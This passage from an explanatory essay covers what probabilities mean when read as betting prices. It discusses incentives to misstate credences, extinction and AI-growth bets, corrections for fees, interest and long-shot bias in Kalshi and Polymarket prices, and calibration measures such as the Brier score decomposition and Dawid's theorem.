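Imprecision can also cost money. Suppose someone offers this forecaster a ticket on the bill for 65 cents, then a ticket against it for 30 cents. Both prices are above what the forecaster will pay, so the forecaster declines both, although buying both would have guaranteed a profit of 5 cents. A defender of imprecise probabilities can answer that the forecaster should consider the two offers together, but that is harder if they come a week apart. A range can also leave a decision open. If it pays to hire compliance staff when the bill's chance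 is above 65%, a forecast of 70% settles the matter but a range of 60% to 75% doesn't, though the range may be the more honest answer when evidence is thin.

Shafer, Gillett and Scherl (2002), in *A new understanding of subjective probability and its generalization to lower and upper prevision*, ask whether a person believes he could make a lot of money at the stated prices, rather than whether he is willing to pay them. Under this interpretation, a forecaster can stand by a price, or a pair of prices, without offering to trade with anybody.

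### An opponent who knows more

An offer to bet is evidence about the outcome. Suppose a stranger offers the forecaster a ticket on the bill for 65 cents, 5 cents below the fair price. The forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the stranger already knows how the vote will go and would sell only if the bill were going to fail. A stranger who didn't know would make the offer either way. The chance that the bill passes and the stranger makes the offer is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the chance that it fails and the stranger makes the offer is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Given the offer, the probability that the bill passes is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%, so the ticket is overpriced at 65 cents. The forecaster can refuse it and still have meant the 70%, because that was the probability before the offer.

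Berkovitz reports that de Finetti worried about this too, because a bookmaker gives people a reason to hide their real credences. An extreme case shows how. The forecaster must name a price p, and an opponent who knows the result then decides whether to buy or sell. If the bill passes, the opponent buys and the forecaster loses 1 − p. If it fails, the opponent sells and the forecaster loses p. A forecaster with a credence of 70% expects to lose

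0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

The forecaster loses 42 cents on average by naming the honest 70 cents and 30 cents by naming $1, and therefore does best by claiming to be certain.

### Bets nobody can collect

A person who bets on human extinction and is right can't collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity, had the optimist pay first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on its surface. He has since made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, for $250 up front against $500.

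The terms of the bet are evidence of Yudkowsky's credence only if nobody else will lend to him. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50%, since he then repays $200 half the time. But turning $100 into $200 over 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and a bank that lent him $100 wouldn't get its money back after extinction either. If he can borrow for less than 5.5% above inflation, a bank loan is better for him than the bet, however likely he thinks extinction is. If he can't, the bet is a cheap loan, even for someone who expects no catastrophe. The bet is therefore a poor way to measure a probability, though it does put two reputations at stake in public.

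A milder version of the problem affects bets on events that would change what money is worth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. His side breaks even on average if the probability of winning is 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%, so at face value its members think the chance is at least 20% and their opponents think it is at most 20%. If MacAskill's side expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them in an economy growing that fast, its break-even probability rises to 33%.

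### Measuring a credence without an opponent

A lottery with known odds can replace the bookmaker. The forecaster chooses between two tickets, each with a prize of $100. One wins if the bill passes, the other if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. A forecaster whose credence is 70% prefers the ticket on the bill if 50 of the balls are red, and the ticket on the bag if 90 are. The forecaster's credence, in per cent, is the number of red balls at which they have no preference between the tickets. Caution about money doesn't distort the result, because the tickets have the same prize and differ only in the chance of winning.

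To reward honesty, the experimenter first asks how many red balls would make the ticket on the bag as good as the ticket on the bill, and only then picks the number of red balls at random. If the bag holds at least as many red balls as the forecaster said, the forecaster gets the ticket on the bag, and otherwise the ticket on the bill. If the honest answer is 70, a forecaster who says 60 may get a bag with 65 red balls when the ticket on the bill was better, and one who says 80 may miss a bag with 75. The method fails if the event changes the value of the prize, so it can't measure a credence in extinction.

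A scoring rule can also replace the opponent, but only if it is proper, meaning that honesty earns the best expected score. *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes an improper rule. A player divides a dollar of play money among three colours, a light flashes one of them, and the player keeps the money on that colour. If the colours have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the player expects 50 cents a round from putting the whole dollar on the 50% colour, and less from any other division, including one that matches the chances. The forecaster who faced the all-knowing opponent had the same incentive to exaggerate.

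The Brier score removes the incentive, because a forecaster who has credence q and states p adds (p − q)² to their expected penalty. De Finetti came to prefer measuring credence with a penalty of this kind rather than with bets.

Small distortions carry little penalty. Saying 75% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, so a forecaster with something to gain from a rounder or more dramatic number may well accept it. Caution also affects the forecast again if the experimenter pays cash according to the score. Rewarding forecasters with chances of winning a fixed prize avoids this, for the same reason as in the lottery.

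### Money behind the forecast

In 2012 the television host Joe Scarborough called Nate Silver a "joke" for giving Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election in what Scarborough considered a 50-50 race. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver offered him a $1,000 bet, later $2,000, with the money going to the American Red Cross. The New York Times, which then published Silver's blog, was unhappy about the offer. Tabarrok (2012), in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, argued that the newspaper should require such bets, because a bet costs people who don't believe what they say more than it costs people who do.

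Silver's bet was at even money, though, so it tested only whether he thought Obama's chance was above 50%. To test whether he believed the 73.6% forecast, he would have had to be willing to risk about $2,790 to win $1,000 on Obama, and equally willing to risk $1,000 to win $2,790 on Obama's opponent, Mitt Romney. Tabarrok saw this and proposed that the Times bet part of Silver's salary at his model's odds, choosing the side at random and telling him which side only after the election. Tabarrok thought this would make Silver care about accuracy and not about who won.

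The random choice removes the forecaster's financial interest in who wins, but it also removes any average reward for accuracy, because the buyer's gain is the seller's loss and the forecaster is equally likely to be either. Accuracy does reduce the forecaster's risk. On a $1 ticket, the forecaster wins or loses 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't, so the average squared gain or loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is the expected Brier score. Tabarrok's scheme therefore rewards honesty in forecasters who dislike risk, but a forecaster who enjoys gambling has a reason to misstate the odds.

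Glenn Shafer proposes testing forecasters by treating their probabilities as offers to bet imaginary money. A critic accepts bets with a starting stake and cannot add to it. The more the critic multiplies the stake, the more the result discredits the forecaster. In 2016, an imaginary dollar bet on Trump would have become $100 against a forecast that gave him a 1% chance, and about $3.50 against FiveThirtyEight's 28.6%. If a forecast is right, a critic has at most a 1% chance of multiplying the stake by 100.

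Harry Crane, the statistician who objected to the 2016 election forecasts, argues that a probability means something only if the person who states it risks real rather than imaginary money at the price it implies. Crane (2020), in *Mitigating the Freeroll Effect in Statistical Research*, calls this the "fundamental principle of probability". Gamblers use the word "freeroll" for a bet they can win but not lose. Crane (2020), in *Comment on G. Shafer. Testing By Betting*, argues that scientists have a freeroll, because they get the credit for influential findings while society bears the harm from wrong ones. He also thinks the size of the stake matters, since people take a thousand-dollar bet more seriously than a penny bet.

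Crane is right that listeners have reason to doubt a forecaster who would refuse the implied bet at any stake. But a probability can be meaningful without a bet. HuffPost gave Clinton a 98% chance of winning, and her loss counted heavily against that forecast whether or not anyone had bet on it.

A bet can also hide what the bettor believes. *Betting odds* (2015) works through an example from the economist Noah Smith, who bet at 50 to 1 that inflation would exceed 5%, staking the price of a pizza dinner. He then took the opposite side of the same bet with someone else at 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5%, he would gain 25 dinners, and otherwise he would break even. Anyone who saw only the first bet might have thought he feared inflation, when he had just found two people willing to bet at different odds.

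The economist Tyler Cowen fears that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan answers that the tax would fall on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down after constructive criticism. In *What a Bet Shows*, he concedes that a single bet proves little, because someone who loses at 1,000 to 1 may have been foolish only in accepting those odds. He puts more weight on a long record of bets, such as his own 14 wins out of 14.

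### Coherent and wrong

Forecasters can be badly wrong about the world even if they bet money on every number and their numbers are all consistent. Hájek complains that de Finetti's followers allow beliefs "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz replies that de Finetti expected people to use all the available information and to reason rigorously from it. That is a sensible demand, but people can ignore it without exposing themselves to a Dutch book. Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, likewise treats a probability as a statement of what someone can reasonably expect. A woman who wins a lottery with one of a million tickets could not reasonably have expected to win.

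Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 2% chance and dry weather 98% every day, in a city where it rains on 40 days in 100. The two probabilities add up to 100%, so no bookmaker can be certain of a profit from the forecaster on any given day. But someone who pays the forecaster 2 cents each day for a ticket worth $1 if it rains will spend $2 over 100 days and collect $40.

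## Market prices read as probabilities

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges for the kind of $1 ticket described in the previous section. Kalshi's website shows the latest price of each ticket as a percentage, and newspapers now do the same. According to Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, The Wall Street Journal, which gets data from Polymarket under a partnership, has run headlines saying that Polymarket bets put the chance of an event at over 70%. Total trading on the two exchanges since they opened passed $150 billion in April 2026.

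A price of 70 cents shows what somebody paid. For it to mean that the event has a 70% chance, more has to be true:

1. The exchange's resolution criteria describe the event that the reader has in mind.
2. People can trade at about 70 cents now, and fees or a bookmaker's margin don't account for part of the price.
3. The wait for the payout doesn't push the price up or down.
4. The price represents what the traders believe, for example their average credence.
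5. Those beliefs match the world, so that about 70% of the tickets that cost 70 cents pay out.

The Super Bowl bets on Cardi B showed how the first condition can fail. The other four are about money and belief.

### Two prices that add up to more than a dollar

Suppose a "yes" ticket on a bill costs 72 cents and a "no" ticket costs 31. Together they cost $1.03, and the extra 3 cents is the seller's margin, like the extra five points in the bookmaker's odds on the Liverpool match. The usual correction divides each price by the total:

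0.72 / 1.03 = 0.699 and 0.31 / 1.03 = 0.301.

This assumes that the seller marked up both tickets in proportion to their prices. If the seller instead added the same amount to each, that amount was 1.5 cents and the chance is 70.5%. If the seller multiplied the odds of both outcomes by the same factor, the chance is also about 70.5%. The choice of method makes little difference near the middle of the scale.

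How the margin is split between the two tickets matters for long shots. *How to Interpret Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a forum post, gives the example of an event with a 5% chance and a total margin of 5 cents. The long shot costs 5.25 cents if the margin is proportional, 7.5 cents if it is the same on both tickets, and 8.1 cents if the seller scales the odds. Dividing these prices by 1.05, the usual correction, gives 5%, 7.1% and 7.7%, so the corrected price can still make an unlikely event look about 50% more likely than it is.

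In three web surveys, 186 experienced sports bettors turned odds into estimates of how often such bets win. Their estimates were realistic overall, but they failed to adjust them for different margins. They also tended to overestimate how much their monthly results would vary.

An exchange has no bookmaker, so the gap between the prices comes from the traders' own offers. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi on 7 May 2025, when people could bet on whether US inflation for April would exceed 0.3%. "Yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72. The site displayed 28% because "yes" had last traded at 28 cents, which was also the most that anyone was then offering to pay for it. The midpoint between 28 and 32 cents gives 30%.

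Fees widen the gap. In the years that Bürgi and colleagues studied, a trader who accepted someone else's offer paid Kalshi 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per ticket, or about 1.5 cents at a price of 70 cents. Such a trader expects to gain from buying "yes" at 70 cents only if their credence is above 71.5%, and from buying "no" at 30 cents only if it is below 68.5%. If everyone's credence lies between those figures, nobody has a reason to accept either offer and move the price.

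### Waiting for the money

If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 1 / 1.05 today, or 95.2 cents. A 50% chance of that dollar is worth 0.5 / 1.05, or 47.6 cents. Reading that price as a 47.6% probability therefore understates the chance, and multiplying the price by 1.05 gives the correct 50%.

That correction applies to a ticket sold on its own. On Polymarket, a trader can exchange a dollar for one "yes" and one "no" ticket, or exchange such a pair for a dollar. If both tickets cost 47.6 cents, anyone could buy the pair for 95.2 cents and immediately exchange it for a dollar. The two prices therefore have to add up to about a dollar, and a ticket on a question with even chances can stay at 50 cents however long traders must wait for the outcome.

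Delay still distorts prices, because it discourages trading. Suppose a "yes" ticket costs 70 cents, the question settles in a year, and every trader can earn 5% elsewhere. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only for traders whose credence in "yes" is above 73.5% (0.70 × 1.05), and buying "no" at 30 cents only for those whose credence is below 68.5% (1 − 0.30 × 1.05). The price can therefore stay at 70 cents even if every trader's credence is 73%. At 96 cents, buying "yes" would not be worthwhile even for a trader who was certain of it, because 96 cents invested elsewhere would grow to more than the $1 payout.

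The more expensive ticket ties up more money, so its buyers drop out first and its price ends up too low. Prices therefore drift towards 50 cents. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) credits this argument to the economist Werner Antweiler. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of Polymarket's question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" For months a "no" ticket cost around 96 cents, which a naive reader would take as a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Buying $1,000 of "no" would have earned about 4.2% after locking up the money for most of the year, so sceptics had little reason to push the price higher.

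Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket has paid 4% on selected long-running questions since September 2025. How much distortion this removes is uncertain, because estimates of the distortion differ by a factor of ten. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen analysed more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade and found prices off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events. Maresca used language models as traders in a simulated market where the true probability was fixed in advance, and found that moving settlement from four days away to two years away added only 0.72 percentage points of bias. Simulated traders may be more rational than people, and real traders also know less about distant events, so both results can be right.

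Gebele and Matthes found that Polymarket tickets that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week cost less the longer the wait for the payout. Their adjustment for delay removed 48% to 88% of that pattern. However, they left out markets in which the near-certain side later collapsed. Traders could not have known which markets those would be, so some of the apparent discount for waiting may have been reasonable doubt about the outcome.

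### Whose belief the price measures

Even with no fees and no delay, you cannot work out traders' average belief from a price. The economist Charles Manski proved this for a simple model in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005). Each trader in the model has a fixed sum to spend, which is unrelated to their credence. Traders care only about their average winnings, and none is big enough to move the price. Those whose credence is above the price spend everything on "yes", and those whose credence is below it spend everything on "no".

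Let p be the price of "yes" and s the share of the money that goes on it. That money buys s / p "yes" tickets for each dollar in the market, and the rest buys (1 − s) / (1 − p) "no" tickets. Every "yes" ticket has a matching "no" ticket, so

s / p = (1 − s) / (1 − p),

which gives s = p. At a price of 70 cents, 70% of the money belongs to people with credences above 70%. The price does not show how far above.

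The average credence is lowest if those people have credences just above 70% and everyone else is certain that the event won't happen, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49. It is highest if those people are certain that the event will happen and everyone else is just below 70%, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. For any price p, the average lies between p² and 2p − p². At 50 cents the range is 25% to 75%, and at 5 cents it is 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski also showed that the price stays the same if traders see it and move their credences part of the way towards it.

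Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything they have on the slightest edge. They gave traders the same caution as the forecaster in the previous section who valued wealth by its logarithm. A trader of this kind with wealth y and credence q buys

y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

tickets, and a negative number means buying "no". The amount grows in proportion to the gap between credence and price. Purchases balance only when the gaps above the price cancel the gaps below it, so the price equals the average credence, weighted by wealth. In the case that gave Manski's lower bound, the traders only just above 70% would buy almost nothing, the certain ones would bet heavily against the event, and the price would fall to 49 cents, the actual average.

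Wolfers and Zitzewitz then varied how cautious traders were. When credences were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average credence. The gap was larger when opinions were more divided, and largest at prices near $0 and $1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's evidence from real markets is more limited. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a ticket on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than his opponent. Both facts would fit an average belief of between 54% and 59% that Bush would win, depending on assumptions about traders' caution and the spread of opinion. For American football games, they had 1.4 million stated probabilities from a free contest with scoring similar to the Brier score. Market prices were close to the contestants' average, though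 a little further from 50%. But the contestants were not the traders, and the researchers dropped the roughly 40% of players who often answered 0% or 100%. Manski's bounds depend on such extreme opinions, although Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that dropping these players made little difference.

Manski's bounds show that a price alone is weak evidence of traders' average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the average is probably close to the price if traders' beliefs are not too far apart, but a newspaper reader usually cannot check this. In both models, traders with more money have more influence on the price. That would improve the forecast if accurate traders became richer over time, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest they might. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that 1% of Polymarket's profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.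 But traders' results were only modestly consistent from month to month, and even that consistency might result from which traders were in the sample.

A price can also forecast well without matching the traders' average belief. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, a 2004 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's result "something of a red herring" for that reason. A researcher can ignore the traders' beliefs and check whether about 70% of tickets priced at 70 cents paid out.

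### Long shots

Gamblers on horse races have long lost more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. If the same holds on an exchange, cheap tickets win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones win more often.

Bürgi and colleagues compared prices with outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where they could, the price on each of the ten days before that. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money.

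A 5-cent ticket that pays $1 and wins 3% of the time loses buyers 40% of their money on average, but a reader who took the price as a 5% chance would be off by only two percentage points.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) measures both the loss and the error on Polymarket, using 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For tickets below 10 cents, the results depend on the averaging method. Polymarket often groups related questions under one heading, such as a question for each candidate in an election.

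| What counts equally | Buyers' average return | Share of tickets that won, minus average price |
|---|---|---|
| Each question | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Each dollar spent (for the return) or ticket bought (for the error) | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each group of related questions | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

In the first row, buyers lost money even though their tickets won slightly more often than the prices implied. This can happen because the return divides each error by the price, so errors on the very cheapest tickets dominate it. The 19.3% loss is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. On average, then, an 8-cent price on Polymarket was a good guide to the probability, but results differed by subject. Buyers of long shots lost money in politics and crypto under both main methods, and made money in sport, though the gain in sport was too uncertain to rule out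 zero.

The estimated size of the bias therefore differs between the two exchanges. Part of the difference comes from method, since Bürgi and colleagues weighted every recorded price equally and included fees, which Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out. The bias on Kalshi also seems to have weakened in 2025.

One cause may be that people like to bet on things happening. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders buy too much "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". Headlines usually quote the "yes" price.

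### Subject, time and size of trade

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on both exchanges to work out how prices should be corrected for different subjects and times. The method estimates an exponent b for each group of trades. Ignoring a second term for any general lean towards "yes" or "no", it gives

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^b.

A price needs no correction when b is 1 and is too close to 50 cents when b is above 1. For Kalshi's political questions between two days and a week before closing, b is 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7, a probability of about 83%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for a 70-cent price in other Kalshi markets.

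| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket. Comparing prices directly with results, without assuming any formula, shows the same pattern. Kalshi tickets priced at 75 cents won about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the political trades cover only 850 separate events and Le estimates that about half of the variation in b across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise.

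Bürgi and colleagues disagree with Le about politics and crypto. In their Kalshi data, the bias was too weak to distinguish from zero in politics and strongest in crypto, where Le finds almost none close to settlement. The two analyses measure different things. About two thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues recorded were at most 10 cents or at least 90, while Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Le also gave large trades more weight, which raised b for political markets by 0.33 on average. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the bias in both politics and crypto.

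In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less accurate as probabilities in large trades than in small ones, although large trades might be expected to carry better information. The value of b was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 tickets and 1.19 for single tickets, so a 70-cent price meant about 81% in the large trades and 73% in the single-ticket trades. Le found no such difference in sport, and the difference in politics on Polymarket was too uncertain to count as a finding. Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by average trade size and found the bias in all of them, though it was largest in the group with the biggest trades.

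Prices are generally less accurate further from settlement, as the argument about waiting would predict, but they can also go wrong close to it. Moshrefi studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games in spring 2026. Prices were accurate from about four hours to half an hour before the end of a game, but in the last ten minutes of hockey games, tickets at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing tickets overpay for insurance. A simpler possibility is that looking only at the last ten minutes picks out games in which no comeback happened, which traders could not have known at the time. When a trailing hockey team equalises, the game goes into overtime, so the minutes before its goal are no longer the last ten.

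Moshrefi also found that Kalshi charges too much for parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. If two independent events are priced at 70 cents each, a parlay on both should cost 49 cents (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). Actual parlays cost more than the product of the individual prices, and the excess grew with the number of events.

In Polymarket's weather markets, favourites were overpriced. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, examined bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, tickets at 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The error on long shots was largest two days ahead, at only about 0.9 points. The overpricing of favourites fits Le's finding that weather prices on Kalshi are too extreme in the final hours.

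Military events may be another exception. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long shots won 52% of the time in Polymarket's military markets, and it describes signs of insider trading there. If insiders trade in these markets, a low price a few days before a strike may mean only that they haven't bought yet.

### Prices as warnings

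Markets have done well against other public forecasts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market forecast of the 2024 US presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based model. Markets did not have this advantage in individual House districts, where Kalshi's markets ran for only six days and attracted little money. These results come from one election, and the problems of judging forecasters on a single election apply to markets too.

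*Whether Is Not When* (2026) examines how useful Polymarket's prices are as early warnings. One day before central-bank decisions, the outcome that occurred was priced at 50 cents or more every time. For geopolitical events that happened, the price was at least 50 cents in only 56% of cases. Polymarket advertises its accuracy, but 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolved "no", so always answering "no" would have been right that often.

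The 56% is a good reason for a newsroom not to wait until a price passes 50 cents before taking a threat seriously, but it doesn't show that the prices were wrong. If the prices are accurate, events priced at 30 cents should happen three times in ten, and each one that does is counted as one the market "missed". Checking whether the price was accurate also requires counting the events at 30 cents that never happened.

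## Probability as a long-run frequency: calibration

People can check a forecaster's probabilities in the same way as market prices. They find what share of the events given a 30% chance happened. The forecaster is calibrated if that share is about 30% and the shares for their other probabilities match too. Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that one day's weather cannot refute a 70% chance of rain, but the results over many days with that forecast can.

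### Checking a record

Suppose a forecaster has made 200 forecasts and used only five different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% | 2 points |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 6 points |

Calibration is perfect when the gap is zero in every row. The usual summary of the gaps is the expected calibration error, which is their average, with each row counting in proportion to its number of forecasts. Here it is

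(50 × 2 + 40 × 5 + 20 × 5 + 40 × 5 + 50 × 6) / 200 = 4.5 points, or 0.045.

Calibration error can jump when forecasts barely change, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Suppose it rains on half the days in a city and a forecaster always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% on every day that turns out wet and 49.9% on every day that turns out dry, the calibration error rises from zero to almost 50 percentage points. People who check real records therefore pool similar forecasts, such as everything from 65% to 75%, and their results depend partly on where they draw the boundaries.

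Höltgen uses a looser definition, under which forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if the probabilities add up to the number that happen. The 200 probabilities in the table add up to 100, and 99 of the events happened. But it is easy to match the total alone. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe a rule that predicts a basketball player's free throws by repeating the last result. It gives 100% after a hit and 0% after a miss, so the sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of hits by more than one. Grouped by stated probability, the same forecasts would look badly calibrated, because the player will miss some of the throws given a 100% chance.

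### How far luck can move the shares

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely see exactly 70% of their 70% forecasts come true. If there are n independent forecasts at probability p, the observed share will be within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p in 95% of such records. For 20 forecasts at 70%, that is 20 points either way, so anything from 50% to 90% is unremarkable. For 100 forecasts it is 9 points, and for 1,000 it is about 3.

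The gaps in the table are well within these limits. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts spread over the same five figures would have an average calibration error of about 5 points by chance alone, so the table's 4.5 points are not evidence of poor calibration. Chance has a larger effect when forecasts tend to go wrong together, as state forecasts do in a presidential election.

FiveThirtyEight had a far longer record. By June 2019 its website listed 107,962 forecasts at 10%, of which 9% had come true. If the forecasts were independent, luck would move that share by only about 0.2 points. So the one-point miss was probably real, unless it came from rounding or many of the forecasts covered related events, but it is too small to matter to most readers.

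A good record is evidence that future forecasts will be calibrated too. Höltgen considers a forecaster whose probabilities are, on average, 20 points too high over a large body of forecasts. If someone picks 200 of those forecasts at random, the chance that the average error in the sample is below 5 points is at most about 10%. With 500 forecasts, it is at most 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the checked forecasts are a fair sample, and a record made up mostly of baseball forecasts is a poor sample of a forecaster's work on elections.

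### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose it rains in a city on 30% of days. Half the mornings are clear, and it rains on 10% of those days. The other half are cloudy, and it rains on 50% of those days. Forecaster A says 30% every day, while Forecaster B says 10% on clear mornings and 50% on cloudy ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is much more helpful.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A's average is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. B scores better, with an average of 0.09 on clear days and 0.25 on cloudy ones, or 0.17 overall.

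The meteorologist Allan Murphy explained such differences in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the average Brier score into three parts. Let o be the base rate, meaning the share of all the events that happened. For each stated probability f, let n be the number of forecasts at that figure and s the share of those events that happened. If there are N forecasts in all, then

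Brier score = o(1 − o) + (sum of n × (f − s)²) / N − (sum of n × (s − o)²) / N.

The first part is the base-rate variance. It depends only on the events, so forecasters can't change it. The second is the calibration error, this time with squared gaps. The third is discrimination, which measures how far the forecaster's groups differ from the base rate, and forecasters want it to be large. (Murphy called the second part reliability and the third resolution.)

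| Forecaster | Clear mornings | Cloudy mornings | Base-rate variance | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Forecaster C overstates the chance of rain by 20 points every day and gets the same Brier score as A. But anyone with C's record can replace each 30% with 10% and each 70% with 50%, which gives B's forecasts. No such correction can turn A's forecasts into B's, because A gives the same probability on clear and cloudy mornings. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair calibration but can't improve discrimination.

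Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, study ways to recalibrate forecasts as they come in. The simplest is to replace each forecast with the share of past events that happened when the forecaster gave that same probability. In the long run, this "calibeating" gives a Brier score at least as good as the original forecaster would have had with perfect calibration.

Comparing Brier scores from different sets of events is risky because the base-rate variance can differ between them. In a desert city where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says 2% scores about 0.02, far better than B, without any skill. Where the base rate is near 50%, a forecaster can also be calibrated without skill. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, remarks that a forecaster who said 50% every day would be roughly calibrated in the Netherlands, but not very useful.

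### Forecasters who expect to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain each day for the next day, knows how all the earlier forecasts turned out, and never breaks the rules of probability. An outsider picks days to check, deciding whether to include each one before seeing its weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, as the number of chosen days grows without limit, the share of rainy days among them will approach their average forecast. If the outsider picks the days with forecasts near 30%, the forecaster must be certain that it will eventually rain on about 30% of them. Dawid found that this theory of coherent credences conflicts with the sensible step of switching from 30% to 20% when a forecaster's 30% forecasts come true only 20% of the time.

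One of Dawid's examples shows why. Each evening, a forecaster names a temperature that the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. To the forecaster, each day is like a fair coin toss, whatever happened before, because the named temperature already takes the past into account. The forecaster must therefore give a probability of less than one in a billion to 80 or more of the next 100 maximums being above the named temperatures. If that happens, the forecaster has to attribute it to luck and carry on.

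Changing the 30% to 20% is incoherent for the same reason. The forecaster already knew about the poor record when saying 30%, so they would be giving one event two probabilities based on the same information.

This troubled Dawid, because forecasters plainly can be badly calibrated and a sensible person should not give zero probability to something that could easily happen. He wrote that his confidence that the theory applies universally was "shaken". Doctors would change or discard a diagnostic program once its output clearly disagreed with reality, and he advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities the same way. He accepted that doing so is incoherent and does not guarantee better forecasts.

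The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but was less worried by it. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he noted that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinitely distant future. He added that a forecaster with a complete set of credences would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible piece of news, which no human could do. This second point weakens the case against recalibration. Real forecasters have not thought through everything they know, so correcting a forecast from 30% to 20% often just completes their reasoning.

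The theorem also depends on forecasters learning the results as they go. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without such feedback, coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. For example, someone who forecasts 50 elections at once from the same polls may suspect that one polling error will distort many of the forecasts.

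### Calibrated without any knowledge

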